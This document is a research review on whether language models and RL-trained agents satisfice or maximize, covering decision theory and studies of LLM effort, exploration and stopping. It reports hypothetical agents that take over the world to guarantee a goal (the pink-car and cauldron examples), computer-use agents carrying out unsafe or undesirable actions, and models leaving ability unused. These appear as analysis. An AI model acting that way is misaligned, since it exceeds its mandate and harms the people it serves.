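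| Attempt | Running time | Advantage when D fails | Advantage when all pass | Advantage when all pass and speed counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 second | +0.25 | 0 | +0.3 |
| B | 5 seconds | +0.25 | 0 | +0.1 |
| C | 40 seconds | +0.25 | 0 | −0.3 |
| D | 10 seconds, once it passes | −0.75 | 0 | −0.1 |

Until all four attempts pass, the training signal distinguishes D from the rest but not the fastest program from the slowest. Once they all pass, each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

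Training can favor one action over another even when their advantages are equal. Under the simplest method described earlier, an action's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Suppose a model writes a fast program 10% of the time, a slow one 60% of the time and a failing one 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.7, so both working programs have an advantage of 0.3. The products are 0.03 for the fast program and 0.18 for the slow one, so the slow program's score rises six times as quickly. By the end of training, the model nearly always writes a working program, and its ratio of slow programs to fast ones is higher than at the start. Real networks share parameters between different answers, so the effect would be less exact.

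Such a model would fall short of the best program because of the habits it had before training, which greater capacity doesn't address. If it had begun by writing fast programs 60% of the time, the same reward would have reinforced those instead. Its preference for slow programs might look like a standard for what is good enough. Running the same training on models with different initial habits could show whether such an apparent standard comes from the reward or from the starting model.

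The flat reward still pushes the model to pass more reliably. At a pass rate of 99%, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one failure. When exactly one attempt fails, GRPO gives it an advantage of about −3.9 and each success about +0.26, after dividing by the standard deviation. These corrections become rarer as the model improves, but they stop only when it no longer fails. Khatri and colleagues added a rule that removes this pressure by dropping a problem once the model has solved it in 90% of its attempts. That threshold is a standard for the probability of success, and it is part of the training procedure, not the model.

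### Every maximizer can be given a target

A result from decision theory shows that there is often no definite answer to whether an agent is trying to reach a target or to get as much value as possible, so this question can't always separate the two kinds of agent. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) starts with an agent that maximizes expected utility, the average of a function U that measures how much it values each outcome. Suppose U never falls as outcomes improve and has a lowest and a highest value. Rescaling U to run from 0 to 1 changes none of the agent's choices. With a technical condition on its jumps, U then has all the properties of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is at most x. If we call that quantity a target, T, then U(x) = P(T ≤ x).

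Let X be the uncertain outcome of an action. If T is independent of X, then

expected utility = sum over x of P(X = x) · U(x) = sum over x of P(X = x) · P(T ≤ x) = P(X ≥ T)

Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as maximizing the chance of meeting an uncertain target.

For example, suppose outcomes range from 0 to 10 and utility is the outcome divided by 10. The matching target is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. A certain 6 meets it 60% of the time. An even gamble between 10 and 4 meets it 70% of the time, because the 10 always does and the 4 does 40% of the time. The gamble's expected utility is also 0.7. The saturated reward from the start of this section corresponds to a target known to be exactly 8, which the certain 6 never meets and the gamble meets half the time.

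Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extended the result to agents that form their own probabilities. If such an agent satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice, nobody can tell from its choices whether it maximizes expected utility or the probability of meeting a target. LiCalzi (2009) treats the two as alternative descriptions of the same behavior.

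Even an agent that always wants more can thus be described as having a target, so the fact that an agent can be described this way is no evidence that it has an aspiration level. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer several interpretations of the target, including a minimum that the agent wants to reach but doesn't know exactly, and say that none fully convinces them.

Even with this result, satisficing still differs from maximizing. Bordley and LiCalzi point out that a satisficer takes the first action that meets its target, while their agent takes the action with the best chance of meeting it. The equation does not include the satisficer's stopping rule.

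The equation also requires the target to be independent of the outcome. Bordley and LiCalzi consider people who raise their target when they see a promising option. In some cases, the same outcomes still meet the target, as when the new target lies halfway between the old one and the outcome. If the old target is 8, an outcome of 14 raises the target to 11 and still meets it, while an outcome of 6 lowers it to 7 and still misses. But other kinds of dependence can produce choices that no single utility function over outcomes explains. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* also shows that a utility function over several attributes, such as a program's speed and readability, cannot always be rewritten in terms of targets.

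### Whose threshold it is

Simon's 1955 paper gives some reason to count a threshold in the reward as the policy's own aspiration level, because the house seller's standard was part of the two-valued payoff. A reward threshold is also more stable than most aspiration levels. A larger network trained on the same tests has the same pass mark, and it earns no extra reward for exceeding it. For predicting the quality of a model's work, it may make little difference whether the standard is in the network or in the reward used to train it.

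The chess network is a good argument for maximization. A satisficer can know that one option is better than another and still take the worse one because it is good enough. This network was indifferent because Ruoss and colleagues' labels gave it no sign that the faster mate was better. If the labels had been 99.7% for mate in three and 99.5% for mate in five, on a scale fine enough to distinguish them, the same training method and the same argmax would have favored the faster mate.

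A network may also learn something other than the threshold, since Turner argued that it need not represent the reward at all. A model trained on pass-or-fail tests might learn to write the kind of program that usually passes, without any internal quantity that separates acceptable programs from unacceptable ones. It could then behave differently from a satisficer if the pass mark changed.

A saturated reward seems to give the policy a standard for outcomes, but not a rule for when to stop optimizing. The standard can explain why a program wins at Go by half a point, but it doesn't limit how much effort the program puts into securing that half point. People usually want satisficing to provide such a limit in a powerful system.

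### From 99% to 99.9%

The two kinds of agent behave differently when success is uncertain. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is painted pink and 0 otherwise. The AI gains nothing from painting a second car, but it still ranks a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success above one with 0.999, so it may go to extreme lengths to make sure that one car is pink.

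A satisficer with a standard for the probability of success would stop trying to raise that probability once it met the standard. The forum question *only optimize to 95* considers this idea for a magic broom that has to fill a bucket and might flood the house to make sure the bucket is full. Its owner could instead ask it to become 95% sure that the bucket is full.

Suppose an agent starts with a 90% chance of success, and each check divides its chance of failure by ten. Success is worth 1. The table shows the probability of success at which each agent stops.

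| Agent | Each check costs 0.01 | Each check costs 0.0001 | Checks are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer of a saturated reward | 99% | 99.99% | Never stops |
| Satisficer that requires 95% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

When the penalty for each check is high, the agents behave identically. The maximizer makes one check, which gains 0.09, and skips the next because it would gain only 0.009. As the penalty falls, the maximizer makes more checks but the satisficer does not. A system moves toward the right-hand side of the table if it becomes more capable, or if it ignores side effects that its designers would count against it.

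The exact form of the standard affects how the agent behaves. A comment in *on wellunderstoodness* imagines an agent that maximizes its chance of filling a cauldron but may not exceed 97%. It might take over the world by a plan with a 2% chance of failure, then build a filling machine just unreliable enough to bring the total chance of success down to exactly 97%. The alternative discussed there is to treat all actions above the required probability as equally acceptable. That removes the reason to add unreliability, but it doesn't rule out taking over the world, because a drastic plan also meets the standard. Whether such an agent acts moderately depends on which acceptable plan it finds first.

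The Go results fit maximizing the chance of winning better than satisficing with a modest threshold. Leela Zero gave up points but lost none of its 200 games. A satisficer that accepted any move with at least a 95% chance of winning should sometimes have taken avoidable risks and lost. However, the opponent was weak and may not have punished such risks.

The chess network left its real chance of winning below what a faster mate offered, but its own estimates were already at or near 100%, so by those estimates a faster mate offered almost no gain. Judged by its real chance of winning, it would seem to pass this test as a satisficer. A fair test has to use the agent's own estimates of its chances, or at least situations where those estimates are accurate.

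Noise makes the test harder still. With a reward of 1 for success, a softmax agent with a temperature of 0.1 would choose a 99.9% chance over a 99% chance only 52% of the time, almost like a satisficer that is indifferent between them. A better test keeps the difference at 0.9 percentage points but varies the two chances of success. The softmax agent would choose the better option 52% of the time at every level. A satisficer that requires 95% and examines options in random order would always choose 90.9% over 90%, because it takes the best option when none meets its requirement. It would choose at random between 96.9% and 96%, because both do.

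## Whether language models stop early with ability to spare

A satisficer leaves some of its ability unused, unlike an agent whose errors come only from limited ability. One way to tell them apart is to compare a model's performance with what the same model can do, instead of with the best possible action. Any shortfall that remains should come from a low standard, because the comparison already accounts for limited ability.

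### Performance measured against ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ran this test on eight language models. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score of random actions, and R_c is the best average score that a policy with the model's capabilities could reach. The measure is 1 when R equals R_c, even if the model is weak, and 0 when the model does no better than chance.

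The models stacked simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In the "information gathering" task, the goal was to build the tallest possible two-block tower. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but builds towers that average 16.4 cm. Limited ability then explains 0.2 cm of its shortfall and unused ability 0.4 cm. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over a random pair divided by the gain its ability allows, which is 1.4/1.8, or about 0.78.

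To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues had each model state the height of one block in a separate task and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations, each time adding such errors to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that appeared tallest.

They treated three other tasks the same way. In "Cognitive effort", the model was given the heights and had to plan two towers as equal as possible. In "Plan and execute", it also had to build them, with a 20% chance that a random action would replace its own and a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia would interrupt it. In the "combined" task, the model was not given the heights, so it had to measure as well.

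The eight models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Each did 30 runs of every task with three, four and five blocks, in March and April 2025. Newer models have superseded all of them. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which often invented the simulation's replies. This is a serious gap now that such models are standard.

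Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the data don't rule out that they did. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and started building anyway.

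One reading of each block is often not enough to tell which is taller. If two blocks are 10 cm and 9 cm tall, the shorter one looks taller 23% of the time after one reading of each, 7% after four, and about 1% after nine.

Still, a model can take fewer readings without wasting ability, because finding the tallest blocks for a tower takes less accuracy than stating their heights. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, took three more readings of the two tallest, and built the best tower. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence than the number of readings, since most models measured less and also built worse towers than their measuring skill allowed.

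### Why the models might have stopped

The models may have had an aspiration level for towers and stopped measuring once they predicted they would meet it. They measured less when the same blocks were part of a larger task, which a fixed standard of accuracy for heights would not explain.

The ratio would not detect a model that always stopped measuring at the same standard of accuracy, short of what it could reach. Such a model would make the same errors in both tasks, which would lower R and R_c together and leave its score at 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. But the number of readings, which they treat as a second measure of goal-directedness, differed between models even when the whole task was to state a height. So some models could probably measure more accurately than their estimated ability implies, in which case the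 ratio understates how much ability they left unused.

Training may also have discouraged effort. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may train models to keep their outputs short and to finish promptly. Each reading would then carry a penalty, as in optimal search, and the model could be maximizing a mixture of tower height and brevity. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence of short answers. It found that models often left out parts of what the prompt requested. In one case, a DeepSeek model wrote 130 words when the target was 1,000, but 712 when a prompt pressed it for detail. An OpenAI model went only from 269 words to 299 in a similar comparison. The paper hypothesizes that training on human preferences taught models to be concise.

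The models may instead have been bad at combining skills. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement when that was the whole task, yet did no better than the others when they also had to plan it. To check whether long conversations were the problem, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they faced the whole task at once, so length was not the main cause. But this procedure also organized the work for them, which would help a model that combines skills poorly.

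Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when instructed to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement doesn't add skill, so this is some evidence that the shortfall isn't purely a lack of skill. Encouragement could have raised an aspiration level or made effort more worthwhile, and the result doesn't distinguish between those two explanations. Even with encouragement, the model remained well short of its estimated ability.

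### A stable ranking is not a stable level

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in another task, where a tower kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model, not the task.

But a ranking only compares models with one another, so it doesn't show that any one model's aspiration level would stay the same if its ability changed. Models that differed in how much effort counts against reward, or in how well they combine skills, would also keep the same order from task to task.

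A better test would be to change the quality of the measurements. Suppose a model takes four readings of a block, each with a typical error of 0.8 cm, so their average has a typical error of 0.4 cm. The table shows what should happen if the typical error of each reading falls to 0.4 cm.

| What determines when the model stops | Readings before | Readings after | Typical error of the average after |
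|---|---|---|---|
| A standard of accuracy of 0.4 cm | 4 | 1 | 0.4 cm |
| A fixed cost for each reading | 4 | About 2.5 | 0.25 cm |
| A habit of taking four readings | 4 | 4 | 0.2 cm |

The second row assumes that the harm from a wrong height is proportional to its typical error. With an error of σ per reading and n readings, the model minimizes kσ/√n + cn, where k is the harm per centimeter and c is the cost of a reading. The best n is proportional to σ^(2/3), so when readings are more precise, the model takes fewer of them and still gets a more accurate result. Only the model with a standard of accuracy gains no accuracy from better readings. Everitt and colleagues kept the error at 10% throughout, so their data cannot distinguish these cases.

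### Stopping because of a mistaken belief

Later studies have mostly used other measures. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 100 web searches and 100 page visits for each question in a hard set. It used about 14 searches and 1.4 visits on average and answered 12.6% of the questions correctly. According to Liu and colleagues, it stopped because it judged that its answer was sufficient or that it was stuck.

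These questions each have one right answer, so an answer that falls short of it can't be good enough, even though stopping this way resembles Simon's stopping rule. The model was usually wrong about what it had found. Showing it the remaining budget after each step raised its accuracy to 14.6%, a small gain given the margins of error, though two other models also improved. With the budget shown and a limit of ten calls per tool, it reached 12.8% with 8.5 searches, so part of its unused ability lay in how it searched rather than how long it searched.

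Overconfidence can make a maximizer stop early. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' decisions to accept or decline were consistent with maximizing expected utility given their own estimates of success, but every model overestimated its chances. In a separate experiment on longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

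For example, suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a further check deducts 0.05 points but would correct half of all wrong answers. If a model estimates that its answer is 95% likely to be right, it stops, because the check would add only 0.025 points on average, less than the deduction. If the answer is actually 60% likely to be right, the check would have added 0.2 points on average. An observer who knew only the actual probability might conclude that the model had accepted 60% as good enough.

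Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such beliefs inside a model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the closest successor to the block experiments. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to reach a goal square on a grid while seeing the whole map. Its moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. They trained a classifier to reconstruct the map from the model's internal state. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one.

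Much of this model's shortfall may therefore come from an inaccurate internal map of the grid and not from unused ability. The 57.9% figure is rough, however, because the classifier identified only around 70% of the squares correctly and a wrong move can match the reconstructed map by luck. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead toward the goal.

The model's errors also had a consistent direction. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Settling for a good-enough route would not explain why the errors led to the key.

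Agents can also waste ability by continuing too long. *BAGEN* (2026) found that agents more often underestimate than overestimate how much of their budget the rest of a task will take. In one case from *R^3-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-Chat had ten actions to share among six programming problems. It used all ten on one problem, failed to solve it, and never opened the other five, although eight actions would have solved four of them. Everitt and colleagues' ratio would presumably be low for such an agent too, so a low ratio alone doesn't show that an agent stopped early.

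*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports something closer to satisficing. When choosing their own learning goals, most models preferred easier goals than people did and, unlike people, tended to pick the first one available. But GPT-4.1's sensitivity to the order of answer options suggests that a model may favor the first item on a list whatever its value. A good test would put an unacceptable goal first, since a satisficer would skip it.

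### Calculating the right action and taking another

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler kind of early stopping. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models 50 presses to earn as much as possible from a set of buttons with different average rewards. With 10 buttons, the models with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried only 6.5 on average, and they rarely tried a new one after the first 10 presses. With 20 buttons, the largest models tried 45% of them.

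In a further experiment, the researchers told the 27-billion-parameter model to use a standard algorithm called UCB, which scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus for buttons with few presses, then presses the one with the highest score. The model's written calculations pointed to the correct button 87% of the time. But in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and it pressed the highest-scoring button it had already tried 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction). By the researchers' definitions, those two choices differ only when the algorithm selects an untried button, so the model mostly failed to try new buttons when its own calculations favored them.

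This behavior resembles a satisficer that finds a good button and stops looking. However, when the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as UCB. Its unused ability lay in exploration, since it could pick out the best of the buttons it knew. A satisficer with a modest threshold would have accepted any button that met it.

Training made the models explore more. Reinforcement learning on the rewards increased the share of buttons that the smallest model tried by 12%. Adding a bonus of 1 during training for each untried button the model pressed raised the share from 50% to 70%. These results come from small, old models, and Schmied and colleagues called for tests on frontier models.

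### Choosing the preferred option

The best-known evidence that language models maximize comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a random utility model in which the value of each outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of preferring x to y is

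P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. The formula fitted the choices of larger models better. Their preferences also contained fewer cycles, with less than a 1% chance of one among three random outcomes for the largest models.

Random utility and some forms of satisficing can produce the same choices, so this fit is not evidence against satisficing. In a separate, more informative test, the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and checked how often each model named the option with the highest fitted utility. Models with greater general ability did so more often, and the largest did so more than 60% of the time.

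A satisficer that picks at random among k acceptable options names the best one 1/k of the time, or 50% with two options and 33% with three. To name the best option more than 60% of the time, it would often need a threshold so high that only one option passed. The rise in this share with ability also fits noisy maximization better than a fixed threshold. But the share doesn't measure how much utility the models lost when they missed the best option, since they may have named a close second.

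Naming a painting also takes almost no work, so the test gives a model little reason to stop early. In the block experiments, finding the best option took effort, and the models fell short of it. Zhou and Ackerman found that models with clear preferences did not write better when a preferred outcome was at stake. A model can therefore choose its favorite from a list and still do too little to find or achieve the best outcome.

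In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five language models with 360 people on three psychological tests. In one, players draw cards from four decks and have to learn which decks pay best over time. All five language models beat the people, and a learning model fitted to the choices indicated that the language models more consistently chose the deck with the highest learned value. Four performed almost as well as standard algorithms. Trying all four decks takes little exploration, which may be why these models did not show the weakness that Schmied and colleagues found with 10 and 20 buttons.

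### Failing to stop at a target

If language models generally tended to stop at "good enough", they should easily stop at a target given in their instructions. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four simple simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model. In one simulation, both models mostly succeeded in keeping a single quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up or down.

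Problems appeared when the models had to manage two independent quantities. After behaving sensibly for a while, they often pushed one quantity far above its target. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini added larger and larger amounts until the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target of 100.

The model was not maximizing its reward, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe its behavior as runaway maximization. Each unit it added earned 1 point, but once the distance from the target exceeded 10, each unit of distance carried a 10-point penalty. Near the end of that run, the model added 325 units in one step, which earned 325 points and left it with a penalty of 109,840, so adding nothing would have been better. One explanation they offer is that the model was copying the pattern of its own recent actions, which fits well with the steady increases of five units at a time.

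Another simulation gave points for two quantities, with diminishing returns on each. Claude 3.5 Haiku started with totals of 110 and 120 and could add ten units per step. In one run it put nearly all of these units into the first quantity and finished with 1,076 and 154. Before a further penalty for imbalance, this earned about 254 points under the simulation's formula, compared with 337 for an even split.

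In a harvesting simulation, GPT-4o mini made the opposite mistake. It let the resource grow to its maximum of 20 units and then took two, three and four units in rotation, although under the regrowth formula it could have taken five at every step indefinitely. A single aspiration level can't easily explain both this restraint and the runaway additions. The study doesn't report how often each kind of failure occurred, and some runs had no failures.

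Agents can also fail to stop when the goal itself is bad. *Just Do It!?* (2025) gave computer-using agents tasks that they should have questioned or abandoned. On average, the agents showed an intention to pursue the goal regardless of feasibility, safety or reliability in 80.8% of cases. They acted on these intentions less often. OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview, for example, showed such an intention in 73.3% of cases and completed the undesirable action in 43.3%. Some of that difference may reflect limited skill, in which case a more capable agent with the same tendency would do more harm.
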